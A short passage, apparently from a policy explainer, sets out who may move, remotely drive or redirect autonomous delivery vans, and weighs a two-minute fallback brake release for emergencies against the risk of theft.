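| Move one van at walking pace from beside it | The officer's credential or the operator's approval |
| Drive one van remotely | A trained driver, a secure login and a tested link |
| Stop or redirect many vans | A second person's approval and a limit on the number of vans |

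The power to move a single van is the hardest to arrange. Requiring approval by telephone protects against thieves, but San Francisco's emergency dispatchers spent much of the blackout on hold. If the operator didn't answer within two minutes, a van could release its brakes for pushing, provided it was on level ground and its cargo stayed locked. A thief who waited two minutes might then push away one van at walking pace. That risk seems acceptable if the alternative is that firefighters can't move a van blocking their station.
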